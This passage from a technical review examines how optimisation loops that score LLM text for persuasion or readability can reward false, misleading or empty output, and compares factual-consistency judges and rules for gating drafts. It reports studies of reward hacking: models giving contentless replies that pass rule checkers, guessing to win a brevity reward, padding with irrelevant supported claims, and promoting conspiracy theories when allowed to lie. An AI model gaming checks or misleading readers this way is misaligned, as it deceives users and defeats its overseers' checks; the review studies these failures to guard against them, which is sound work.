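Prompts also had large effects. Of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, the most persuasive was an instruction to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. But with the facts-and-evidence prompt, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, by 14 percentage points in one study and 10 in another.

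Asking for facts probably produced more falsehoods because it led GPT-4o to make more claims. The model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. If we take those figures as 25 and 10, the prompt roughly doubled the number of accurate claims, from 8 to 16, and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from 2 to almost 10.

The study also gives some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. In general, the more claims an LLM made, the more it persuaded. But among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. Telling a model to make information up didn't help either, as the last row of the table shows. (This is a weak test, because the instruction added so few inaccurate claims.)

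The second step of the argument therefore holds if a text with 16 true claims and 10 false ones is more persuasive than a text with 8 true ones and 2 false ones, and the model can't find 26 relevant claims that are all true. This can happen even if a lie is no more persuasive than a true statement. A better-informed model might find enough true claims to avoid the trade-off. In the conversations that a statistical model predicted to be the most persuasive, the LLMs made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation.

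The supervised training raised accuracy by almost five points with no significant change in persuasion, which is the study's best evidence that the two don't have to conflict. Many of the conversations that the Llama models were trained to imitate came from GPT-4o, so they may have picked up some of its accuracy along with its style. The result shows that more accurate text can persuade just as well. A search for persuasive text may still not find it, and accuracy fell when Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies by predicted persuasion.

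*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared how well an LLM persuades people of true and false conclusions. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an LLM argue either for or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. With the standard GPT-4o, which had permission to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The sizes of these two changes did not differ significantly.

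If true and false texts had the same distribution of persuasiveness, selecting the most persuasive would not change the share of true ones. Equal averages would not guarantee this, because selection depends on the most persuasive texts. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points after arguments against a theory, and 7% after arguments in favour. This suggests that the most persuasive arguments may more often be for the true side.

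The choice of scorer also matters. In that first experiment, people rated the strength of the arguments for the conspiracy at 4.11 out of 5 on average and those against it at 3.84, so a loop that maximised such ratings might favour the false side. A loop that maximised sharing might do the opposite. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that proportion by at most 8.8. The posts were never published, and people may behave differently when posting for real.

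Two other studies suggest that a score for persuasion can reward both good and bad arguments. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simulated courtroom, both false information and appeals to logic were associated with larger changes in a juror's belief. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared debate strategies evolved to persuade with strategies evolved to be correct. Those evolved to be correct often did better on the training questions, but those evolved to persuade frequently matched or beat them on new ones. This may be because a debater has an opponent who can expose false claims, while the author of a sales pitch usually doesn't.

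### Whether the search reaches false text

Even if some false text has the top score, a loop can't select it unless the model writes it. Models differ greatly in how often they write false text. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave explicit permission to invent evidence to four models that were among the most advanced at the time. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in 21.4%. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

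When arguing for a conspiracy, Claude raised belief by 23.2 points and Gemini by 16.1, even though 40.7% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's. The models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but it fits the finding that false claims add to persuasion only through their number.

A model that usually refuses to mislead gives less protection in a loop than in a single conversation. If GPT-5.2 had a 21.4% chance of promoting the theory on each independent attempt, and the scorer rewarded agreement with the theory, best-of-16 would return a text promoting it 98% of the time. The model probably complies more readily with some theories than others, so the chance would be lower for many of them.

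Telling the model to be accurate is a simple way to reduce false text in the search. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even when promoting a conspiracy. In those conversations, 5.9% of claims were false, compared with 22.8% in the previous experiment, which did not include the instruction. Belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, so the instruction mainly weakened the arguments for them.

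Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o ended up not promoting the theory at all, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even in the other 85%, the model had only 64% of its earlier effect. But it could still mislead people with mostly true claims, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points.

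El and Zou's models were similarly told to stay true to the product description in sales pitches and faithful to the facts in social media posts. Flagged claims still became more common in most runs. The two findings are compatible because nothing in the conspiracy experiments rewarded GPT-4o for ignoring its instruction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, training reinforced whichever text the readers preferred, whether or not it followed the instruction, so exaggeration became more likely if an exaggerated pitch won.

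Every model in *Moloch's Bargain* had the instruction, both before and after training, so the experiment can't show how much disinformation there would have been without it. The instruction may be one reason the rates stayed so low. To find out how well such an instruction works, researchers would need to optimise the same model with and without it.

Prompt optimisation has an extra weakness, because the text that the optimiser rewrites may include the instruction to be accurate. If accuracy lowered the persuasion score by a few points, an optimiser could delete that instruction, just as Wahi's optimiser deleted the tax rules.

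### Passing the test without answering the question

The same problem occurs in tasks that don't involve persuasion. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that come with rules a program can check, such as how many numbers the answer must contain. The program doesn't assess whether the response answers the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation to one request, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This response got full marks from the program but an average of 2.00 from the judges.

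This example assumes less than the argument about false texts. An empty reply, with five numbers and nothing else, gets the same full marks as a proper answer that contains exactly five numbers. To be favoured in training, it only has to be easier to write, and it is, because a long explanation could break the rule by mentioning a sixth number. Training that reinforces whatever passes will therefore tend to reinforce empty replies.

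Yoon and colleagues trained small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) using the program's verdict as the reward. Averaged over five setups, the rate of following the rules rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every setup. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how well the responses answered the request, not just whether they were true, but a response with almost no content also gives readers almost no accurate information.

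The publicly released OLMo 3 models show a similar pattern. They include three pairs from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In each pair, the later model followed the rules more often but gave worse answers. The training also covered other tasks, so the rule checker may not be the only cause.

To correct the problem, Yoon and colleagues developed CALIF, a method that adds a second signal to the reward. CALIF uses the original model to calculate how probable a response would be if the request did not include the extra rules. A response that follows at least one rule earns a bonus if this probability lies between those of two reference responses, one written with the rules and one without. If the probability is above that range, the response earns nothing, because rewarding high probability without a limit had led models to repeat predictable phrases. With CALIF,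 the models followed the rules 34.6% of the time and response quality averaged 4.59. They kept less than half of the original gain in rule-following, but their answers were about as good as before training.

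## What a factual-consistency judge checks and what it misses

CALIF protected the quality of answers without checking their claims against any source. A factual-consistency judge does check them, so it can catch an invented claim even in readable or persuasive text. But agreement with a source is only part of what people mean by accuracy.

### Four kinds of accuracy

A text is *consistent* with its source if the source supports every claim in it, and *true* if its claims match the facts. It is *complete* if it includes everything its readers need from the source, and *not misleading* if they come away with correct beliefs. These properties can come apart, as in four invented versions of the medicine leaflet:

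| Version of the leaflet | Consistent? | True? | Complete? | Not misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a wrong dose from the approved leaflet | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adds that bleeding is more common in older people, which is true but not in the approved leaflet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out the blood-thinner warning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps every warning, but opens with "Nobody in the first trial had stomach bleeding" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

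In the last version, suppose the approved leaflet also mentions that the first trial had only 30 patients. A trial that small would miss a side effect that affects 1 person in 100 74% of the time (0.99^30), so the opening line is true but reassures people for no good reason.

Most judges test only whether evidence documents support a statement. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks such judges, defines its subject this way. A judge needs better evidence to get closer to truth, and its verdicts then depend on what that evidence contains. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked LLM-written biographies against web searches and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. The biographies were the same, but a true claim with no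 evidence gets the same label as a false one.

Misleading text is harder still to detect, because each of its claims can pass. In Costello and colleagues' study, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even in the conversations with the most accurate claims. Presentation matters too. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) classed 25.2% of a large sample of Chinese health headlines as relying on suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once. The most direct test is to ask readers what they concluded, as Guidroz and colleagues did with comprehension questions.

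### Checking Draft C claim by claim

A typical judge works in four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims that can each be right or wrong independently.
2. Find the parts of the source that bear on each claim.
3. Label each claim *supported*, *contradicted* or *not found*.
4. Combine the labels into a score or verdict.

Suppose Draft C, which has the highest readability score, reads: "This medicine relieves pain. Take two tablets a day. It has no side effects." The first three rows below show the usual check, which compares the draft's claims against the source. The last three show the reverse check, which splits the source into claims and looks for each one in the draft.

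| Direction | Claim | What the other text contains | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft to source | The medicine relieves pain | The same use | Supported |
| Draft to source | The dose is two tablets a day | The same dose | Supported |
| Draft to source | The medicine has no side effects | A list of side effects | Contradicted |
| Source to draft | The dose is two tablets a day | The same dose | Supported |
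| Source to draft | The medicine can cause stomach bleeding | "It has no side effects" | Contradicted |
| Source to draft | People who take blood thinners must not use the medicine | Nothing | Not found |

Only the reverse check detects that the warning is missing, because no claim in the draft corresponds to it. If the LLM deleted "It has no side effects", the draft would get full marks on the usual check, even though it would still lack the warning and the list of side effects.

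The usual way to combine the labels is *precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the total. Draft C scores 2/3, or 67%. If it had 40 claims and the same single error, it would score 97.5%, so a draft can score high despite containing a dangerous claim. A judge could instead fail any draft with a contradicted claim, but one wrong label would then be enough to reject a good draft.

### What the reverse check needs

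If a claim in the draft is not found in the source, the draft has added it, though it may still be true. Checking in the other direction, from source to draft, finds omissions. Some of these may be harmless, since a simplified leaflet has to leave some things out, so this check needs a list of the claims the draft must keep. For a medicine leaflet, someone with medical knowledge should probably write that list.

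*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) uses an LLM to look for a list of key facts in each summary and, separately, to verify the facts that the summary states. Compared with human labels, GPT-4o scored 0.935 on finding the key facts and 0.774 on verification. The two scores use different measures, so they are only weak evidence that omissions are easier to detect than factual errors once someone has listed the key facts.

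Some measures of completeness only count claims. VeriScore, the system that Amatya and colleagues used, calculates recall as

min(1, S / K)

where K is a fixed number of claims, set at 20 for biographies. This measures how much a text contains, not whether it contains the right things. A leaflet with 20 supported claims about storage, packaging and the colour of the tablets would get full recall without a single warning. Such padding is common. Amatya and colleagues compared several models, and for each one that wrote long answers, 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the request.

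### How the steps go wrong

Splitting a text into claims involves judgement. FActScore, an influential system from 2023, used a method specific to biographies, splitting them into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information. SAFE (2024) added a step that rewrites vague references, since nobody can check "it can also cause this" in isolation. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that someone could verify and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. Even so, when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

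The judge then needs the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an LLM assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house and answered that it couldn't tell from the passages it had retrieved. An LLM judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

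Kumar and colleagues tested three LLM judges with and without the source. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good claims a judge accepts and the share of bad claims it flags. Guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but paying more did not make up for withholding the source.

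A judge doesn't need the whole source to check stated claims. In the same study, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as with the full text. But that 11% has to be selected, and search tools tend to favour similar wording. *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) took questions for which two such tools had picked the correct answer, then reworded that answer to resemble the question as little as possible. The tools then picked it only about 30% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, but simplification also replaces words, such as "anticoagulants" with "blood thinners". A leaflet is usually short enough to give the judge in full, which avoids the problem, and the reverse check needs the full text anyway.

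The judge's labels are least reliable when it rejects a claim. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The two labellers agreed on just 78% of the claims, so some of the difficulty lies in the task.

### The main designs

*Entailment models* are small language models trained to label one text as following from another, conflicting with it, or neither. SummaC, an early judge for summaries, applied such a model to pairs of sentences and combined the results. QAFactEval instead generated questions and compared the answers found in the summary with those found in the source.

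*Small trained checkers* estimate the probability that a source supports a claim. They differ mainly in their training examples. FactCC was trained on summaries with artificially inserted errors, MiniCheck on examples written by an LLM, and FactCG on claims that require combining several facts. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared such checkers on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The better version of SummaC scored 67.3, MiniCheck 76.5 and FactCG 78.5. Their checker, trained to give a claim and its paraphrase the same verdict, scored 79.7. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, extended this idea and reached 81.6 with 3% of the labelled examples used for FactCG.

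*LLM judges* cost more to run than these small specialised models, but they can explain a verdict and handle looser rewording. *DocScope* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 to 0.88 between several leading LLMs and human labels on factual consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best judge design depends on how closely a draft follows its source's wording. Kumar and colleagues found that an entailment model given the source caught 92.7% of the errors in answers based on retrieved passages, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase heavily, the entailment model's balanced accuracy fell to 52.2%, barely better than guessing. An LLM judge is probably the better choice for a simplified leaflet, which also paraphrases heavily.

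Using an LLM for only part of the judging may help. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted more and more errors into answers and tracked how steadily each judge's score fell. When an LLM split the text and an entailment model labelled the pieces, the score had a correlation of −0.82 with the number of errors, where −1 would be ideal. The correlation was −0.63 for an LLM that judged the whole answer directly, though that LLM was smaller, which may account for part of the gap.

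### Accuracy on a current benchmark

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on the benchmark's 29,320 test claims, level with the best system then on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test, ran it once and published every verdict.

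GauntletScore splits each claim into parts, puts questions about them to up to three models, and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson compared it with each of the models working alone:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
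| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The balanced accuracies are within about two points of each other, but the judges make different mistakes. Model A accepts almost a third of unsupported claims, while Model C accepts a fifth and wrongly rejects a fifth of the supported ones. For a medicine leaflet, a *false pass* (accepting a text that is false or inconsistent with its source) is usually the worse mistake, so the third column matters more than the last.

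False alarms add up quickly over a whole text. Suppose an accurate leaflet contains 20 claims, and the judge's errors are independent. With GauntletScore's rates, the chance that all 20 pass is

0.825^20 ≈ 0.02

With Model A's rates it is 11%. Requiring every claim to pass would therefore reject nearly all accurate leaflets. Real leaflets should pass more often, because their claims are plainer than many in the benchmark and a judge's errors tend to cluster. GauntletScore accepted 96% of supported claims on the easiest of the 11 datasets for such claims. At that rate, 44% of accurate leaflets would pass.

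Accuracy also varies a lot between datasets. On one set of expert questions, GauntletScore and the six leading published systems all scored between 59% and 61%, which may reflect doubtful labels as well as difficult claims. On summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore identified 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and Model A identified 21. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that Model A got wrong, in eight cases because it checked one sentence at a time and found a single wrong detail. An LLM-simplified leaflet is likely to contain the same kind of error, such as one wrong dose among many correct statements.

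The benchmark's labels don't distinguish claims that contradict the source from claims that don't appear in it. The benchmark also doesn't test for omissions, so a judge could rank first on the leaderboard and still miss every warning that a text leaves out.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

An LLM judge's verdict also depends on the wording of its instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took published judge prompts and wrote four paraphrases of each. For example, one original asked whether a response was "understandable", and a paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Five LLMs then judged the same texts under every version.

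When a judge rated how faithfully an answer followed its evidence, from 1 to 5, agreement between reworded versions of the instructions averaged 0.69 on the same scale from chance to perfect. The five models ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Ratings of correctness against a known answer were less stable, at 0.47. Running an identical prompt several times gave 0.89, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80 across a mixture of tasks. The measure counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, so a simple pass or fail might be more stable than these figures suggest.

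The order of a judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved the exceptions in a safety policy to the front without changing their content, which flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs. Those judges checked for unsafe content, but a factual judge's instructions also contain exceptions, such as which omissions to allow.

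One remedy is to run several wordings of the prompt and combine the results. On three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found that scores from a single standard prompt correlated with the ratings at 0.42 to 0.49, while the average of five wordings correlated at 0.54 to 0.55. None of the three datasets tested factual consistency alone. Accepting a score only when more than half of the wordings agreed gave correlations of up to 0.63, but this excludes the disputed cases, which are probably the hardest.

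### Rewording the claim

A judge should give the same verdict to two claims with the same meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims from scientific papers. Each claim was paired with a table or figure that supported it and an altered one that refuted it. An LLM reworded the claims in ordinary ways, such as correcting the grammar or making the tone more cautious, and was told to keep the facts unchanged. Eleven open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters then judged the original and reworded versions.

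Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, but between 2.4% and 16.8% of individual verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the type of rewording. Flips in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average, so a judge with stable accuracy on a benchmark can still reverse its verdict on a particular leaflet. Some of these flips would probably have happened without any rewording, because each verdict came from ten random samples and a close vote could change if the sampling were repeated.

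Cautious wording had the most consistent effect. It made all 11 models more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted, raising the average probability of acceptance by 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of this increase is legitimate, because "approximately 46.6%" is a weaker claim than "46.6%" and is compatible with more evidence. But when Wu and colleagues excluded rewordings that put a hedge before a number or comparison, the effect on the model they checked was almost as large.

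Four researchers compared samples of the old and new claims and judged that the meaning was the same in 81.8% of cases, but they often disagreed about which claims had changed. Some of the flips may therefore be correct responses to a real difference in meaning.

A team can run similar tests on its own judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates two kinds of test, one using edits that should change the verdict and the other using edits to wording or layout that shouldn't. In a leaflet, changing "two tablets" to "ten tablets" should turn a pass into a fail, while changing "two tablets a day" to "two tablets daily" should make no difference.

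### From "may" to "is"

A rewrite can keep every fact but change how certain it sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the image showed, but an LLM's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

Belem and colleagues call this *certainty distortion* and treat it as separate from factuality. To measure it, they had GPT-5.4-mini compare each original with its rewrite and decide which expressed more certainty. People agree only weakly about such comparisons, but the model's answers were closer to the consensus than the average person's.

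When five LLMs simplified sentences from X-ray reports for patients, they changed how certain 12.5% to 26.8% of the sentences sounded. When scientific findings were rewritten as news, the figure was 44% to 75%. In the medical tasks, four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it. Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty.

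The changes can also accumulate when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, as in a refinement loop. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced distortion in paraphrased scientific findings only from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also removed most of the bias, since increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

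A strict consistency judge should catch an increase in certainty, because "may cause bleeding" does not imply "causes bleeding". This works only if the claim-splitting step keeps the word "may". A decrease is harder to catch. If "causes drowsiness" in the approved leaflet becomes "may cause drowsiness" in the draft, the draft passes the usual check, because the stronger claim supports the weaker one. The reverse check, which tests whether the draft supports the source's claims, can find the problem, but only if it compares the strength of the two statements. A reverse check that looks only for the topic would pass a draft that changes "Do not take this medicine with blood thinners" to "You may want to avoid blood thinners".

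## Ways to combine the score with a correctness check

A correctness judge affects an optimisation loop only through the rule that uses its findings to choose between drafts. Some rules let a large gain in readability outweigh a false claim, while others reject any draft that contains one.

### Four rules and three drafts

Let P be a draft's readability score and K the correctness score that the judge gives it, both from 0 to 1. There are four common rules:

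| Rule | The loop keeps the draft with |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | the highest P + w × K |
| Penalty | the highest P − λ × (detected errors) |
| Gate | the highest P among drafts with K of at least τ |
| Correctness first | the highest K, using P only to break ties |

The team chooses the weight w, the penalty size λ and the threshold τ. Suppose the judge gives the three leaflet drafts these invented correctness scores:

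| Draft | Readability (P) | Correctness (K) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Drafts A and B are both accurate, so the 0.02 gap between their scores comes only from the judge's imprecision. Draft C states that there are no side effects and leaves out the blood-thinner warning.

Under the weighted sum, B beats C when

0.74 + 0.96w > 0.88 + 0.70w

which means a weight above 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A beats B when 0.02w is more than 0.12, which means a weight above 6. The loop therefore keeps Draft C for weights below 0.54, Draft B for weights from there to 6, and Draft A for anything higher.

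The wide range of weights that picks B can shrink as the loop produces new drafts. Suppose a later round produces Draft D, which lists the side effects but omits the blood-thinner warning, and scores 0.84 for readability and 0.91 for correctness. B beats D only if the weight is above 2. A team that had chosen a weight of 1, easily enough to reject Draft C, would end up with Draft D.

A penalty can be equivalent to a weighted sum. If the loop measures errors as 1 − K, then P − λ(1 − K) equals P + λK minus the constant λ, so both rank drafts in the same order. A penalty on the number of errors is a different rule. Draft C has two errors, the false statement and the missing warning, so any penalty above 0.07 per error puts B ahead. A wrong dose also lowers the score by the same amount in a long leaflet as in a short one. With K as the share of correct claims, it would count for less in the long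 one. The team can set a larger penalty for a wrong dose than for a wrong tablet colour. Google's simplification system used a penalty, subtracting an error score from the readability rating.

A gate stops readability from making up for errors. With τ at 0.95, A and B pass and B wins, while Draft C would fail even if its readability rose to 1. Any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.96 gives the same result. Above 0.96 and up to 0.98, only A passes, and above 0.98 no draft does. The threshold also has to suit how the judge measures correctness. If K is the share of supported claims, a forty-claim leaflet with one wrong dose scores 0.975 and passes at 0.95. A better gate for medicine leaflets would reject any draft that contains a contradicted claim or omits a required warning, if the judge's false alarms were rare enough.

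If the team ranks drafts by correctness and uses readability only to break ties, it picks Draft A, which is 0.12 less readable than Draft B and only 0.02 more correct, a meaningless difference. Exact ties are rare, so readability rarely affects the choice. The team can fix this by treating similar correctness scores as equal. If all scores of 0.95 or higher count as equal, A and B tie on correctness, and B wins on readability.

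### Why a sum can reward wrong answers

The clearest comparisons of sums and gates come from training models' weights on problems with checkable answers. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models both for being correct and for a quality that was easier to achieve, such as brevity. When they added the two rewards, the total kept rising while correctness collapsed. One model, asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, answered 1 with no working, when the correct answer is 4. When the easier reward was for fast programs, models wrote programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

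Their mathematical model explains why. Suppose an LLM can either guess or work carefully. A guess is always short and is right 10% of the time. A careful answer is both right and short 10% of the time, and right but long another 81%. If an answer gets one point for being right and one for being short, a guess averages 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 points and a careful answer averages 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01. Training therefore moves towards guessing, even though careful answers are right about nine times as often.

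A weight on correctness can reverse this, but only if it is larger than 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of long careful answers that are right. In the example, ρ is 0.9, so a weight of 1.2 is enough. For a weaker model with a ρ of 0.2, the weight has to be above 5. This may be why Li, Woo and colleagues found that a weight safe for one model size failed for another.

If an answer can get the point for brevity only when it is right, a guess scores 0.20 on average and a careful answer still scores 1.01. Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a gate of this kind. Given four attempts at each maths problem, the model got at least one right on 58.1% of problems, compared with 22.0% after training on the sum of the two rewards. The gated model's answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone, so the gate kept much of the benefit of the brevity reward.

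The same arithmetic applies to prompt optimisation. A prompt that always produces very readable leaflets can have a higher average total than one whose leaflets are usually correct but less readable. However, Li, Woo and colleagues could check correctness reliably, whereas a judge that compares a leaflet with its source makes more mistakes.

*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) trained a model with a less reliable check. An LLM judge compared the model's mathematical proofs with human-written solutions to decide whether they were correct, and also rated their reasoning. With a gate, wrong proofs got no reward, and the trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems. With a plain weighted sum, it solved 39.13%, and 34.2% of the wrong proofs still got high marks for reasoning. The result favours the gate, but the difference is only three problems out of 46.

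### When correctness earns too much

A loop can also give correctness too much weight. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions using retrieved evidence, and varied the weight on faithfulness to that evidence. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 increased a faithfulness score from 58.7 to 82.6 and accuracy from 74.56% to 75.12%. At a weight of 1, faithfulness reached 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.05% because the model had started to hedge. The changes in accuracy are small and could be partly due to chance.

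In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a small model earned a point for each sentence of its reasoning that a checker found faithful to the source, and lost a point for each of the others. The model learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so its training also needed a penalty for sentences that were correct but redundant. Amatya and colleagues found a similar weakness in FactGRPO, a training method whose reward depends mainly on how many claims are supported. Irrelevant padding can therefore raise the reward.

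A gate weakens this incentive, because correctness above the threshold does not raise the score. But an almost empty leaflet can still pass unless the gate includes the reverse check for missing claims.

### What a gate costs

The most obvious drawback is that the gate rejects some good drafts. Suppose a loop requires GauntletScore to accept every claim in a draft, and the checker's errors are independent. About one in 47 accurate twenty-claim drafts would pass at the checker's average error rates, and between one in two and one in three at its best rate for supported claims. The rejections may also be biased. If a judge wrongly rejects heavily reworded claims more often, the gate favours drafts that copy the source's difficult wording.

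A second problem is that if every draft fails and gets zero, the scores don't show which drafts are closest to passing. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this in *Hallucination-R1*, where they trained a model to reword questions so that other models would answer them wrongly. An LLM judge gave zero reward to any rewording that changed the question's meaning. They expected this to leave too few useful rewards at the start, so they first trained the model just to keep the meaning and vary the wording. The share of rewordings that passed rose from 64.7% for the original model to 80.4% after this first stage and 87.5% after the second.

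A loop that doesn't change weights can use the ranking from *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which puts all passing prompts ahead of all failing ones. It orders the passing prompts by score and the failing ones by how close they come to the threshold. If the only drafts were Draft C and one with a correctness of 0.90, the loop would keep working on the second, even if Draft C were far more readable. This ranking should guide the search but not decide what to publish. If no draft passes by the end, the company can keep using its approved leaflet.

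Another option is a smooth gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one for weight training, in which the reward is

K + g × (other rewards), where g = K / (1 + e^(−K))

The multiplier g is 0 for a completely wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a completely right one. With readability as the other reward, Drafts A, B and C would score 1.42, 1.47 and 1.11, so B would rank first. A smooth gate gives partly correct drafts some credit, but it also lets readability make up for some errors. When Tu and colleagues let wrong proofs receive a partial reward, the trained model solved 41.30% of the problems, which was two fewer problems than with the hard gate.

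Drafts also tend to settle just above the threshold. With a gate at 0.95, a version of Draft B with a readability of 0.80 and a correctness of 0.95 beats the original, so the loop will lower correctness to the threshold if that raises readability. Noise in the judge's scores makes this worse by letting some drafts below the threshold pass. If a draft's true correctness is 0.94 and the judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, the draft passes 31% of the time, and at least one of 16 such drafts is almost certain to pass. Judging the winner again catches many of these lucky passes, but not errors the judge misses every time.

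*LazyMem* (2026), which trains a model to keep useful notes from earlier messages, combines a gate with graded scores. Notes that the source doesn't support at all earn nothing. Partly faithful notes pass the gate but earn less than fully faithful ones, so making a note more faithful can still raise its score after it passes.

### Gating a prompt is different from gating a text

Li, Shi and colleagues set a threshold for each measure other than the score. They define the best prompt as the one with the highest average score among those whose averages on the other measures are all above their thresholds. They knew of no earlier prompt-optimisation study that used such hard limits.

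A prompt can pass a gate on average correctness even if some of its leaflets have serious errors. Suppose a prompt produces leaflets with a correctness of 0.98 in 93% of cases and leaflets as bad as Draft C in the other 7%. Its average correctness is 0.96, so it passes a gate at 0.95. To prevent this, the loop can limit the share of leaflets that fail. After choosing the prompt, the company also has to check each new leaflet, because a prompt with a good average can still produce an unsafe one.

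Testing enough cases per prompt is also harder with two measures. Li, Shi and colleagues searched 100 prompts for the one whose news summaries best matched human-written ones while staying within a length limit. Their method dropped the worst prompts in stages and used the remaining tests on the others. In the two settings with the clearest difference, it found prompts that achieved more than 80% and 90% of the best possible score, compared with 20% to 50% when all prompts were tested equally. A chosen prompt that clearly broke the length limit counted as zero, so equal testing probably often chose prompts that only seemed to meet it. A noisy correctness score would cause the same kind of mistake, though this experiment tested only a length limit.

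### Where to put the check

A loop can check every draft for correctness, only the winner of each round, or only the final text. With 50 rounds of 16 drafts, that means 800 checks, about 50, or one.

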